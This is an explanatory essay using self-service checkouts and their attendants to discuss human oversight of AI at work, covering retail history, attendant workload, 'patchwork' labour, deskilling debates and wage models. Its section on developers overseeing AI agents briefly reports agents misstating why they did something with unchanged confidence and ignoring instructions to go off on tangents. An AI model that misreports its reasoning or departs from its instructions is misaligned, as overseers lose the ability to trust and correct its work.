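# What self-service checkouts and similar systems suggest about human oversight of AI at work

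## Self-service checkouts and the jobs they changed

A self-service checkout, or self-checkout, is a till where customers scan, bag and pay for their goods themselves. A shop worker, called the attendant, stands nearby to deal with problems and usually looks after several machines at once. A cashier at an ordinary till scans every item for one customer at a time.

AI is changing other jobs in a similar way. A programmer who used to write code may now spend the day reading code that an AI system wrote, and a customer-service clerk may handle only the conversations that a chatbot could not finish. Like the attendant, they watch work and correct it instead of doing it from start to finish. Shops have used this arrangement for about forty years, which makes the checkout a good place to start, although it is only partly comparable to AI.

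### From the counter to the self-checkout

*The Surprising Way a Supermarket Changed the World* (Ross, 2016) describes how shoppers at old-style groceries handed a list to a clerk, who put the order together. Clarence Saunders replaced these clerks with self-service when he opened the first Piggly Wiggly in Memphis, Tennessee, in September 1916. American Heritage describes a shop with turnstiles at the entrance, one winding aisle of goods within easy reach, and a checkout counter at the exit. The Tennessee Magazine cites a June 1913 newspaper report about a self-service grocery already open in Walla Walla, Washington, although Saunders often gets the credit for inventing the format.

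Paid staff continued to run the counter at the exit for another seventy years. Their main piece of equipment, the cash register, began as a way to watch workers. According to The Wall Street Journal's opinion column *The Self-Checkout Revolution* (2024), James Ritty, a bar owner in Dayton, Ohio, invented it because bartenders kept stealing from the open cash drawer. The register displayed each sale and punched a record on paper tape, so the owner could compare the day's total with the cash. Cashiers keyed in prices by hand until June 26, 1974, when Sharon Buchanan, a cashier in Troy, Ohio, rang up the first sale by barcode. The item was a shopper's gum, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Supermarket Scanner Changed the Way We Buy Groceries Forever*. With barcodes, cashiers no longer had to read each price and key it in correctly, which made the task simple enough to hand to customers.

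David R. Humble, who ran an electronics company, reportedly had the idea for self-service checkouts in a Florida grocery queue, when an impatient customer grabbed the scanner from a slow cashier. According to Coffey's *The rise and fall of self-service checkouts*, the prototype reportedly took three years and $5 million to develop, and went into a Kroger supermarket in Atlanta in July 1986.

Shoppers did less of the cashier's job at the early machines than they do at today's. Schoenburg (1990), reporting for the Associated Press, described a lane made by a company called CheckRobot, then in use at 11 supermarkets in the United States and Canada. Shoppers scanned packaged goods and weighed their own produce, and a conveyor belt ran backwards if anyone put an unscanned or switched item on it. They then took a receipt to a central cashier to pay. CheckRobot sold the lanes as a solution to slow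 queues and a shortage of young workers. A spokesman for the food workers' union doubted that many customers would think it a convenience "to do the work for the store". Adoption was slow. Zimmerman (1995), in *KROGER TESTS SELF-SERVICE CHECKSTANDS*, found the same chain still running a trial in Kentucky nine years after Atlanta.

Self-checkout spread through US supermarkets around the turn of the century. The share of supermarkets with it rose from 6% in 1999 to 38% in 2003, according to *Pseudo-Automation* (Moradi, Levy and Cheyre, 2025), an interview study of American cashiers. Convenience Store News' *Self-Scanners Growing in Popularity* attributes the 6% to the Food Marketing Institute, the grocers' trade association now known as FMI, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Call it the real express lane* gives a figure of about 16% for a date between those two years. These figures count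 shops or grocers that had the machines, so a supermarket with one machine counts as much as one with twelve. They don't measure how many purchases went through the machines.

Covid-19 increased demand for the machines a second time, because shops were short of staff and shoppers wanted to keep their distance. Coffey cites a count of 191,000 machines worldwide in 2013. Manufacturers delivered 217,000 new ones in 2023 alone.

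### How common they are now

Published figures for current use run from about a third to more than nine-tenths, mostly because they measure different things.

The best series on self-checkout's share of purchases at US grocers comes from FMI's yearly industry survey. Fortune (2023) reports that self-checkout accounted for 30% of transactions in 2021, almost double its share in 2018. In the 2026 edition, summarised by Markenson (2026), the share is one-third, compared with about 60% for lanes with a cashier. Grocery Dive notes that this edition drew on more than 42,000 grocery stores. It seems that most of the increase came with the pandemic and that growth has been slow since then.

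A higher figure, 54% of transactions, comes from a 2026 study of losses at self-checkouts at 39 retailers, led by Matt Hopkins of the University of Leicester for the industry group ECR Retail Loss. The retailers are across Europe, and the 54% applies only to stores that have self-checkout (Convenience Store, 2026). Self-checkout purchases make up a smaller share of sales, 41%, according to RetailDetail, because people with a full trolley tend to go to a cashier.

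Counts of retailers are harder to use. Fortune reports that 96% of retailers in FMI's survey offer self-checkout, while Moradi and colleagues give the same figure as a share of grocery stores. These are different measures, because a chain can offer self-checkout without having it in every store. According to the Wall Street Journal column, a 2023 survey for NCR Voyix, which makes the machines, found that only "more than half" of US food and grocery retailers offered it.

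*Please Wait, Help is on the Way* (Eom and Schneider, 2024) uses survey answers from 95,355 hourly workers at large American retail and food-service companies. In grocery, 58% of workers said their workplace had self-checkout, compared with 30% across all the sectors covered. The respondents were recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements rather than a random sample, so the percentages are approximate.

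Some retailers have recently cut back on self-checkout. The British chain Booths removed nearly all its machines, and Target limited many American shoppers to ten items at self-checkout. TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026) reports that 36% of 340 retail operators in a 2026 survey by Toast, which sells till systems, planned to invest in self-checkout, down seven percentage points from the year before. The survey figure covers investment plans, so the fall doesn't mean that shoppers have stopped using existing machines.

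### One purchase, step by step

A shopper brings a tin of soup, some loose apples and a bottle of wine to a common type of self-service checkout, which has a scanner, a touch screen and a scale under the bagging area.

1. The customer passes the tin's barcode over the scanner. The machine looks up the product and adds its price to the bill.
2. The customer puts the tin in the bagging area. The machine compares the weight there with the weight on record for that product. If they differ, the sale stops and the attendant has to come over, look, and clear the fault. This can happen when a customer has only moved a bag.
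3. The apples have no barcode, so the customer picks them from a menu and the machine weighs them. It has only the customer's word for what kind of apples they are.
4. The customer scans the wine. The machine blocks the sale until the attendant has checked the customer's age.
5. The customer decides against the soup. On many machines only the attendant can take a scanned item off the bill.
6. The customer pays, and the machine processes the payment.
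7. The customer bags everything and leaves. The attendant may or may not be looking.

At a self-service checkout, the machine does the arithmetic, weighing and charging, while the customer does nearly all the handling that a cashier used to do, without pay. This is why Moradi and colleagues call the technology pseudo-automation. Piggly Wiggly had shifted the clerk's work to shoppers in much the same way in 1916.

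The design also included a role for employees. A patent for one such machine, in the Canadian Intellectual Property Office's database, includes a "supervisory employee" who can enter product codes for beginners and receives information about goods without barcodes. In the early 2000s, the Los Angeles Times article *Self-Scan Checkouts Register With Grocers* described one cashier for each bank of four machines, who helped with problems and checked identification. Newer equipment changes some of the steps. At the clothing chain Uniqlo, radio tags identify the goods, so the customer doesn't have to scan anything. Some supermarkets use cameras and software to compare what a customer scanned with what went into the bag.

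The checkout alerts attendants to some problems, but they have to notice others themselves. When a customer scans a bottle of wine, the sale cannot continue without an attendant. A second bottle left unscanned in the trolley never touches the scale, so if the shop has no cameras that look for this, no alarm goes off and the shop loses the bottle unless the attendant happens to notice.

### Terms for the work that is left

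The wine and the weight mismatch are exceptions, which are cases that the machine or the customer cannot complete without a worker. The bottle in the trolley is an error but not an exception, because nothing alerts the worker to it. Errors can go unnoticed in this way in any job that consists of handling exceptions, so the number of exceptions cleared is a poor guide to the number of errors caught.

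An automated system has a human in the loop when a person must check or approve what it does, or is able to correct it. An attendant who has to approve every sale of alcohol is in the loop, and so is one who stands ten metres away and could intervene if something looked wrong. Only the first has to make a decision each time, and the second may be busy at another machine when a decision is needed.

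An oversight role is a job, or part of a job, spent monitoring, reviewing or correcting an automated system. Few people do this all day. A supermarket worker may attend the self-service checkouts in the morning and run a staffed till in the afternoon, and a lawyer may check an AI system's draft between meetings with clients.

Deskilling can mean that a job comes to require less skill, or that a worker loses skill, usually for lack of practice. Arguments about automation often confuse the two. Barcodes caused the first kind in one part of cashiering, because reading and keying prices no longer mattered much. Either kind can happen without the other. A job can still require the old skill on the rare day when the system fails, even though the worker has had no chance to keep it up. A skilled worker who takes a simpler job stays skilled for a while, but the employer has no use for the skill.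 Below, "the job needs less skill" and "the worker loses skill" are separate claims that need separate evidence.

### Overseeing AI at work

Oversight of AI in workplaces mostly takes three forms, and each has a rough counterpart at the checkout.

One form of human oversight is approving an AI agent's actions. An agent carries out a task through a series of steps in other software, such as changing files, sending messages or paying invoices. Its operators can set it to wait for a person's approval before certain steps, much as a self-service till does when a customer scans wine. A second form is reviewing output, as when an editor reads a machine translation or a programmer reads AI-written code before it goes into use. The closest equivalent in a shop is the employee who compares a receipt with the contents of a trolley. A third form is taking over difficult cases, as when a chatbot passes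 an angry or complicated customer to a clerk. Similarly, cashiers at the remaining staffed tills get more of the big and awkward purchases.

The resemblance is weaker in where errors arise and what they cost. The figures for checkout losses below come from Hopkins's study.

| | Self-service checkout | AI system at work |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the work | The customer, using the machine | The AI system, on a person's instructions |
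| Who makes the errors | Mostly the customer, by accident or on purpose; sometimes the machine, as with a false weight alarm | Mostly the AI system; sometimes the person who instructed it badly |
| Who checks | The machine's scale and any cameras, then the attendant | A worker, sometimes helped by automatic tests or a second AI system |
| What a missed error costs | On average €2.50 for a missed scan, €1.50 for a wrong item chosen from the menu, €88 when a customer leaves without paying (University of Leicester) | No typical figure: anything from a clumsy sentence to a wrong payment or a mistaken diagnosis |

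An attendant, then, mostly supervises customers through a machine. A worker who oversees AI checks something that the machine itself produced.

Mistakes at a self-service checkout are easier to check for than mistakes in an AI-written summary of a long contract. A checkout attendant can compare the bag with the screen in a few seconds, and the scale has already provided one measurement that did not depend on the customer's honesty. A contract summary may read well and still omit an important clause, and the sure way to find out is to read the contract, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Some AI output is easier to check, such as a program that either passes its tests or fails them, but the value of that check depends largely on how good the tests are.

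Cashiers who oversee self-service checkouts have to deal with customers who can be embarrassed, angry or dishonest, and those whom Moradi and colleagues interviewed described a good deal of conflict as a result. A reviewer can reject an AI's draft without that kind of confrontation. But the errors a cashier misses are mostly small, and the shop bears the loss. When a reviewer passes a bad AI output, the person harmed may be a patient or client who never knew that anyone was supposed to be checking.

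Amazon's Just Walk Out system is much closer to the AI case. In shops that use it, cameras and sensors track what each customer picks up, and the system, rather than the customer, works out the bill and takes payment when they leave. Moradi and colleagues describe a 2024 report by the news site The Information that about 70% of transactions in 2022 had needed manual review by a team of roughly 1,000 people in India. Amazon denied that human reviewers watched shoppers remotely and said that the workers were labelling and annotating data, a standard part of building AI. If the report was right, the reviewers' job was closer to overseeing AI than any checkout attendant's is, because they checked a machine's record of what a customer had taken, and did so after the customer had left.

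## How the cashier's work was divided between customers and attendants

While scanning the shopping, a cashier at a staffed till also identifies loose fruit, checks the age of anyone buying alcohol and notices what is still in the trolley. Self-checkout divides these jobs between the customer, the machine and the attendant.

| Job | At a staffed till | At a self-service checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning and bagging | Cashier | Customer |
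| Identifying loose produce | Cashier | Customer, or the attendant if the customer gets stuck |
| Taking payment | Cashier | Machine |
| Checking age, taking items off the bill | Cashier | Attendant, after the machine has stopped the sale |
| Making sure that everything is on the bill | Cashier, while scanning | Scale and any cameras, plus the attendant's eyes |
| Showing people how the till works | Not needed | Attendant |
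| Clearing false weight alarms | Not needed | Attendant |

Checking that everything is on the bill changed more than the table suggests. Shops teach cashiers routines for this. One store manager told Moradi and colleagues about two, BOB ("bottom of the basket") and LISA ("look inside for all items"). Cashiers can follow these routines while scanning because they handle every item. Attendants handle none of the items, so checking becomes a separate task that consists mostly of watching people.

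Pseudo-automation makes this watching hard to avoid. A shop can train cashiers, time their work and dismiss those who do it badly, but it has very little control over a customer who scans carelessly, and the next customer may be using the machine for the first time.

Shoppers may not realise how much the attendant still does. In *AI in Context*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Mateescu and Elish (2019) describe how one of them put bananas on a self-checkout scanner, saw the right code appear, and was impressed that the machine could recognise fruit. The attendant laughed and explained that she had seen the bananas and typed in the code from her own workstation.

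Shoppers also do not always choose the machines freely. At the Los Angeles supermarkets that Mateescu and Elish visited, senior management set targets for the share of shoppers using self-checkout, and staff at one store were trying to reach 30%. One cashier believed that the store deliberately understaffed its tills so that long queues would push customers to the machines. A store manager said that self-checkout freed cashiers to help elsewhere in the shop, which is compatible with the cashier's account.

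### What 22 cashiers described

Moradi and colleagues give the most detailed account of the attendant's side. They interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in two rounds. They found the first ten in January 2023 through a workers' rights organisation and the online forum r/retailhell. Because this group might dislike self-checkout or their managers more than most cashiers do, the researchers recruited another twelve through a Facebook advertisement for people who listed cashiering or similar work as their job. The two groups gave much the same answers.

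The interviewees came from 15 US states and worked in supermarkets, big-box stores, dollar stores and several other kinds of shop. All had worked at both self-service and staffed checkouts in the same store, so they could compare the two.

The sample leaves out many people, though. Only two of the 22 had stopped working as cashiers, so it includes few people who lost their jobs, left because of stress or won promotion. Everyone needed at least a year's experience with self-checkout, which excludes the many workers who leave retail sooner. The interviews were online and in English, and none were with customers.

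These gaps matter most for job losses, because anyone who had lost their job to a machine was unlikely to be in the sample. Most interviewees knew about the threat but didn't plan their careers around it. One said that self-checkout had cut nobody's hours at his health-food store, because the store had never found enough people to fill the hours in its budget. Another had asked for a third employee at his small shop and got a self-checkout machine instead, which the general manager jokingly called the third employee. Moradi and colleagues count self-checkout as a "so-so technology", economists' term for one that reduces the demand for labour without raising productivity much.

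Among people who kept their jobs, the study found three changes in the work.

**Several customers need help at once.** A cashier at a big-box store described running between machines to check identification and apply discounts while managers wanted the queue to keep moving. This also makes it harder to watch for theft. A former attendant thought it much easier for customers to leave things unscanned when one employee is watching six or seven people. Another said that some thieves work with a partner, who sets off an alert at a different machine to draw the attendant away. At other times there is almost nothing to do. One attendant in rural Pennsylvania found the job boring for most of a shift and then stressful when a rush came, and another played games on his phone when the manager wasn't around. The Shift Project's *Impacts of Self-checkout Machines in the Workplace* (2024), which uses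 survey data, also associates the machines with greater understaffing.

A cashier at a staffed till meets every customer, while an attendant mostly meets those for whom something has gone wrong. A grocery cashier gave two examples from the day of her interview. One customer called her over to remove organic lemons rung up by mistake, then swore at her when she asked about two unscanned items in the customer's bag. Later she asked two women about some meat at the bottom of their trolley, and they demanded to know why she was watching them.

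**Staffed tills get the harder orders.** Customers with a few simple items tend to use self-checkout, which leaves cashiers with more of the full trolleys. Some interviewees had to scan and bag these large orders alone while a queue watched, and managers often timed them. Mateescu and Elish explain that barcode scanners had already made this kind of pressure possible by letting shops count the items each cashier scans per hour. This split helps make the attendant's shift easier but makes the cashier's harder, and a worker who alternates between the two roles experiences both effects.

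### How attendants avoid accusing customers

Most of the interviewees had little training in dealing with theft. Their employers tended to tell them not to intervene, and one worker explained that a customer might be armed. Yet the attendant was the person most likely to see a theft and was supposed to discourage it while staying friendly. Moradi and colleagues describe two ways of managing this.

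In a tactic called scapegoating, the attendant blames the machine. When customers at one health-food store walked out without paying, staff ran after them and said that the card hadn't gone through, which let them come back and pay without admitting anything. An attendant at a dollar store told customers that everything was automated and that he was only there as a kind of manual. They often answered "Stupid computers", which put them on his side. Because the machines do make mistakes, attendants can plausibly blame them even when an alert was correct.

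In hyperservicing, staff watch customers under the pretence of helping them. A worker at a home-improvement store said that he and his colleagues would keep asking a suspicious customer what they were building and whether they had found everything. Some of these customers left a trolley of expensive goods near the exit and walked away. The worker assumed they had planned to steal the goods, which is plausible, but an honest shopper might also leave after enough questions.

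Hyperservicing is harder than scapegoating because it requires more judgement. Scapegoating usually follows an alert, so the machine has already interrupted the customer and the attendant only has to placate them. Hyperservicing starts with a suspicion, and the attendant has to decide without an alert whether someone is stealing and whether to approach them.

More accurate machines might not make these encounters easier. They would stop fewer honest customers, which should reduce arguments. But Moradi and colleagues point out that if everyone believed the alerts, attendants could no longer blame the computer, and going over to a customer would amount to an accusation. Their interviews can't show which effect would be larger.

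### Patching up other machines

Mateescu and Elish had found a similar pattern in 2018, from 15 interviews and about ten hours of observation in two industries, including grocery retail in Los Angeles, where they spoke to unionised workers and managers. A cashier they call Lisa looked after self-checkout machines in a busy supermarket. She hated working the side with six machines instead of the side with four, because six made it harder to keep the queue moving. Customers who were stuck often froze instead of asking for help, and she had to tell from their posture that they couldn't find the button for paying by card. Another cashier, Luis, had become the person who unjammed the cash dispensers, although this wasn't in his job description.

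Lisa could at least see all of her machines from one spot. Some stores had also begun to let customers scan goods in the aisles with a phone or handheld device, which left customers doing even more of the work but made them harder to supervise. Staff received requests for help with only a rough location, and the customer had often wandered off by the time they arrived.

The other industry was farming. Mateescu and Elish talked to people from family-owned farms about "precision agriculture", in which sensors and software help a farmer decide, for example, how much fertiliser to put on each part of a field. These tools created work too. Farmers had to calibrate sensors, rearrange fields or barns to suit the equipment, and make sense of the data. One farmer from Indiana wished he could be out in the fields more, but said his time was worth more at the computer.

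Farmers had more choice than cashiers about the technology they used. A farmer who didn't trust a new tool could decline to buy it or leave its data unused, though competition and debt limited that freedom. Cashiers had almost no say in whether the store installed self-checkout or how many machines they would watch. Similar extra work can therefore feel quite different to the people doing it.

Fox and colleagues gave this kind of work a name in *Patchwork* (2023), a study of cleaning and waste workers at two American sites that had introduced robots. They define patchwork as the human labour that fills the gap between what AI is supposed to do and what it actually does, and they distinguish three kinds:

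- Compensating patchwork means doing the machine's job when it fails. At the recycling plant in the study, a sorter stood beside the robots nearly all the time to collect valuable plastic that they dropped or missed, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Inside Recycling Facilities and the Robots That "Run" Them*.
- Observation patchwork means watching for breakdowns. The sorters at the plant had worked out their own system of checking the robots every ten minutes.
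- Collaborative patchwork means changing the surroundings to suit the machine, for example by turning a bottle so that a robot can pick it up.

Lisa's job includes all three kinds. She finishes sales that customers can't, watches the machines, and coaches people until they use the machines as the designers intended. Moradi and colleagues add a fourth kind, relational patchwork, for calming and correcting people. Unlike a recycling robot that drops a milk jug, a customer may get angry when someone steps in to fix a mistake.

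Patchwork also takes time away from the rest of a job. Kang and Fox (2022), in *Stories from the Frontline*, followed janitors at an American airport for 20 months after it introduced four floor-cleaning robots. The janitors still had to complete four rounds of their own routes in each shift, and one complained that the robots added ten minutes to a route. Staff shortages also added to their work, because the airport had furloughed most of its 79 janitors early in the pandemic and was still rehiring. Each janitor at work had taken on two or three extra tasks, some from absent colleagues and some from the robots.

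### Whether this is deskilling

Mateescu and Elish conclude that self-service "reconfigured" cashiers' skills rather than reducing them. The attendants they met had to work out why a customer was confused, spot possible theft, keep several problems in mind and sometimes repair the equipment. The researchers found managers assuming that this work needed capable, experienced people. One sales manager usually wanted the store's most experienced cashiers on the self-checkouts, because an attendant who isn't paying attention gives goods away.

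Moradi and colleagues take much the same view, that routine scanning disappears from the attendant's shift while diagnosis, rule enforcement and calming people down take up more of it. Employers and economists may overlook these skills because they look like ordinary politeness. Shop workers seem to value them. In ANU Policy Brief's *Cheap labour is the biggest fear for Australian retail workers*, retail staff rated communication and conflict management as more important to success in their jobs than technical skills, though this finding covers retail in general, not attendants in particular.

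None of this evidence measures skill directly. Both American studies rely on interviews, and neither compared how long newcomers take to learn each role or how many mistakes novices and veterans make. Workers also have reasons to stress how demanding their jobs are. The sales manager's remark is better evidence in that respect because it describes how the store assigned people, but those assignments could reflect trust and attentiveness as much as skill.

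Some evidence points the other way. Several cashiers in Moradi and colleagues' study liked attending self-checkouts because they could stand there until something went wrong. A grocery clerk with 25 years in the business told Mateescu and Elish that computer modules and pamphlets had replaced much of new employees' one-to-one training. This suggests that employers expected new staff to learn quickly, although they may have been wrong or simply trying to save money.

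The attendant's job probably takes at least as much skill as the cashier's. It takes less repetitive skill and more skill with people, which is needed in bursts. Working a staffed till takes about the same skill as before, but more stamina. Neither study gives any sign that cashiers were losing their old skills, and workers who still take turns at a staffed till get regular practice.

Workers disagreed about whether the new role was better. One former cashier enjoyed having a rush followed by a quiet spell, when she could clean up and check the receipt paper. A worker at a health-food store said that most of his colleagues preferred the ordinary till, where they were always busy. Some mainly valued no longer having their transactions timed. Another worker disliked suspecting people and moved to the deli counter.

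### Planning, watching and reviewing an AI agent

Office workers do patchwork too, according to Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025), an advocacy article by one of the researchers who developed the term. Its examples include government staff who take over from a chatbot when members of the public get frustrated, and who find mistranslations in benefits applications.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who used AI agents at work, most of them every day. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most had generous budgets and early access to new tools. At the time of the interviews, in July and August 2025, the participants mostly gave agents small tasks. The tools and developers' habits may have changed since.

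These developers began overseeing the agent before it had done anything. Some wrote a file of standing instructions for each project, or a list of things the agent must never delete. Others kept the default settings, and several felt they had little control over the agent either way.

The next step was planning, in which a developer would agree on a design with the agent and split the job into pieces small enough to test separately. If the agent kept misunderstanding, the developer might write the few crucial lines and let it do the rest. It was hard to know how much to specify. One developer gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent might write code for only that journey, when a good programmer would see that the length of the stop should be adjustable. Developers often couldn't tell in advance which of these obvious requirements they would have to state, and stating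 them all could take longer than writing the code.

An attendant has no equivalent of this planning stage, because engineers designed the checkout long before the shift began and nobody can agree on a plan with each shopper. Developers can use the stage to prevent some errors that an attendant could only catch afterwards.

Developers watched the agent surprisingly little while it worked. Most never made a point of reading its account of its reasoning, and those who looked at it usually skimmed. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were short. The account wasn't fully reliable anyway. One developer estimated that 10% of the time the agent was wrong about why it had done something, and it sounded just as confident when it was wrong. Developers relied on rougher signs of trouble, such as a task taking unusually long. When they did step in, correcting the agent halfway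 often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The developers discussed reviewing finished code more than any other kind of oversight. They compared the old and new versions file by file, ran tests, and sometimes had another AI model judge the result. How closely they looked depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on someone knowing exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

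Reviewing was hard largely because the developers hadn't written the code. One who wanted to make a change as small as a font size had to spend quite some time working out how the program fitted together. Someone who writes a program learns how it works along the way, much as a cashier who scans every item sees what is in the trolley. When an AI agent writes the code or a customer scans the items, the person responsible has to learn this separately, which takes time that the automation was supposed to save. Repairs added to the work because an agent that fixed one fault might also change something elsewhere, so developers felt that they had to review everything again after each round.

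Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that made the reviewing manageable:

- If the plan looked good, developers assumed that the agent had followed it.
- If the code passed its tests, they assumed that it was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and code for anything odd.
- In unfamiliar areas, they trusted the agent.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, and it's hard to see how anyone could read everything a fast agent produces. But the shortcuts are not equally safe. Relying on tests can work well if the tests are good, as several developers pointed out. Relying on the plan is riskier because, according to one of the same developers, agents sometimes ignore their instructions and go off on a tangent. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas seems the worst of the four, because developers are least able to spot mistakes there. One developer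 released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

A developer who rejects some code can see whether the next version is better, but some other reviewers of AI can't see whether their feedback helps. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant's conversations with statistics students and had to comment on at least five a week. The tutors found the task repetitive, felt cut off from the students, and couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. For most of the term the comments made none, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first and allowed the comments to change the assistant only once.

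## Why some automated jobs gained skill and others lost it

An attendant who can calm an angry customer has a useful skill, but the shop doesn't necessarily pay extra for it. Pay depends partly on how many other people could do the same job. When a machine takes over some of the work, that number can go up or down, and workers in apparently similar jobs have ended up with quite different pay.

### Braverman and his critics

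The classic pessimistic account is *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), by the American Marxist Harry Braverman. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) traces his argument to a problem every employer has. A wage buys a worker's time, not a fixed amount of work, so managers look for ways to control how workers use that time. Braverman thought they did this mainly by splitting complex jobs into small, repetitive steps. Each step takes little training, which makes workers cheaper and easier to replace. Managers keep the planning for themselves, which Braverman called the separation of conception from execution. His main example was Frederick Taylor, the engineer who timed workers' movements and prescribed the best way to make each one.

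Deskilling in this sense, where the job needs less skill, describes the timed cashier at a staffed till better than the attendant, who handles the awkward cases. AI agents complicate the argument further. A developer who plans a program and has an agent write it keeps the conception but gives up the execution, which puts the developer on the managers' side of Braverman's divide. Someone who only corrects drafts that other people ordered from an AI system does neither the planning nor the writing.

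Critics accused Braverman of romanticising craft work and of treating workers as passive. Qin and Cheon describe three writers who tried to correct this:

- Andrew Friedman argued that close supervision provokes resistance, so managers often give workers some freedom and try to direct their initiative towards the firm's goals.
- Richard Edwards argued that big firms can control people through formal rules and the promise of a career, as well as through the pace of machines.
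- Michael Burawoy studied a machine shop where workers turned beating their quotas into a game and so helped to drive their own output up.

All three were writing mostly about control. If they are right, an employer can keep control of workers without simplifying their jobs, so we can't tell from the employer's wish for control how much skill a job will need. Other researchers thought that technology generally raised skill requirements, and still others expected a mixed effect. Andrews, in *The End of the (Checkout) Line?*, applied these views to self-checkout in an American supermarket chain and concluded that the effect was mixed, with less scanning and more supervising. That seems correct, but it doesn't help much in predicting what will happen to the next job.

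### Easy tasks and expert tasks

The MIT economists Autor and Thompson make a more definite prediction in *Expertise* (2025). They start with two American office jobs that computers changed a great deal, accounting clerk and inventory clerk, both of which involved plenty of routine work in 1980. Between then and 2018, the number of accounting clerks (including bookkeepers) fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $13 to $18. The number of inventory clerks rose from about 540,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.40.

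Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks remained after computers took over the others. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which takes training. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and kept counting, stocking and weighing, which most people can learn quickly.

Their model ranks tasks by the expertise they require. A person can do every task up to their own level and none above it. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person has to do in full, so the hardest task left in the bundle determines who can take the job. Every job also includes some generic tasks that anyone can do but machines can't.

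In this model, a job's wage rises as automation takes over the easier tasks first, because each qualified worker produces more. When automation reaches the hardest task, the wage drops suddenly, because anyone can do the remaining work and newcomers enter. A worker who has gained from automation for years may therefore lose from the next step.

An invented insurance office with 12 claims clerks shows how this works. Each clerk divides a 40-hour week equally among four tasks, scored here for difficulty: passing on post (0), typing in details (2), checking ordinary claims against the policy (4) and judging disputed claims (8). In the town, 100 people could judge a disputed claim and 500 could check an ordinary one. As in an example from lecture slides by MIT (2026), automation removes a quarter of the tasks. The pay figures are assumptions, chosen only to show the direction of the change.

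| | Before | Typing automated | Disputed claims automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per week, for the same number of claims | 480 | 360 | 360 |
| Clerks needed | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Average difficulty of the tasks left | 3.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Hardest task left | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| People in town who could do the job | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Hourly pay (assumed) | $20 | $22 | $14 |
| Weekly wage bill | $9,600 | $7,920 | $5,040 |

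Software saves the same number of hours whether it does the typing or judges the disputed claims, and either way each clerk handles a third more claims. If it does the typing, the clerks are as hard to replace as before, so they have a good chance of getting some of the gain. But five times as many people could do the job if software judges the disputed claims, so the employer has little reason to share the gain.

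In the typing case, the same 100 people still qualify, so entry has narrowed only relative to jobs that became easier to enter. In a real office, fewer people might qualify, because someone hired mainly for fast typing would no longer be much use.

In either case, the office needs a third more claims to keep all 12 clerks. The wage bill falls further when the disputed claims are automated, so the office could cut its prices more and might attract more business. That could increase the number of jobs, but they would pay $14 an hour, which is a raise for a newcomer who used to earn $12 and a pay cut for a clerk who used to earn $20.

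The disputed-claims column is also based on the assumption that nobody has to check the software. If a clerk must approve each of its decisions and tell good ones from bad, the job still needs someone from the original 100. The office could hire from the 500 anyway and pay $14, but that clerk couldn't judge the decisions. So requiring a person to approve decisions keeps expertise in a job only if the employer hires and pays for it.

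### How well the prediction holds up

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 American occupations. They compared official lists of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They measured expertise by the words in each description, counting rare words that belong to one field, such as "elasticity" in economics, as expert. By this measure, proofreaders became more expert, partly because they no longer had to lay proof and copy side by side on a reading board. Dispatchers became less expert when they stopped rerouting telegraph and submarine cable circuits.

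Pay and employment moved in opposite directions when a job's expertise changed, as the model predicts. When expertise rose over a decade by a tenth of a standard deviation (a tenth of the typical spread between occupations), the job's pay rose by nearly 2% and its employment fell by about 5%, compared with other jobs. Separately, a job that gained 10% more tasks had about 3% higher pay and 14% more employment. A change in the number of tasks can therefore offset the effect of a change in expertise on employment.

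The strongest evidence concerns routine tasks, which made up two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared. Autor and Thompson used the 1977 lists to work out how each job's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks. Pay then fell in jobs where the routine tasks had needed more expertise than the rest of the work, and rose where they had needed less.

This evidence has several weaknesses. Changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the variation in pay growth between occupations. The word-based measure of expertise works badly for managers, whose official tasks are full of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". Autor and Thompson couldn't separate pay cuts for existing workers from the arrival of lower-paid ones. They also concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because firms only need so much bookkeeping.

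The prediction may matter less for cashiers than for clerks because cashiers score well below the average occupation for expertise, so automation had little to remove. The attendant's new tasks might need more skill, but many people can help a confused shopper or watch a trolley. The extra skill won't raise pay much unless employers find such people hard to hire.

### Whether self-checkout is a "so-so technology"

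Automation takes tasks away from workers, but it also makes production cheaper, which can increase demand for the work that people still do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, therefore argue that "brilliant" technologies threaten workers less than so-so ones, which displace people but raise productivity only slightly. In Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, Acemoglu gives self-checkout systems as an example of so-so technology, saying that they reduce firms' costs "a little bit" and give them no reason to hire or pay more.

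The part about productivity looks right. One manager told Andrews that he wanted one person for every four machines because customers could weigh shrimp and key in the code for bananas. Suppose four machines replace two staffed tills and need one attendant, saving the shop one wage of €15 an hour. One additional walkout, at the Leicester study's average of €88, would cancel almost six hours of that saving, before counting the cost of the machines. Only additional losses count, because people steal from shops with staffed tills too.

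In a report cited in Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self-checkout*, an MIT task force reasons that self-checkout probably raises productivity somewhat, since firms would otherwise have stayed with cashiers. That is sensible, but a chain can also buy machines because its competitors have them or because it can't find staff.

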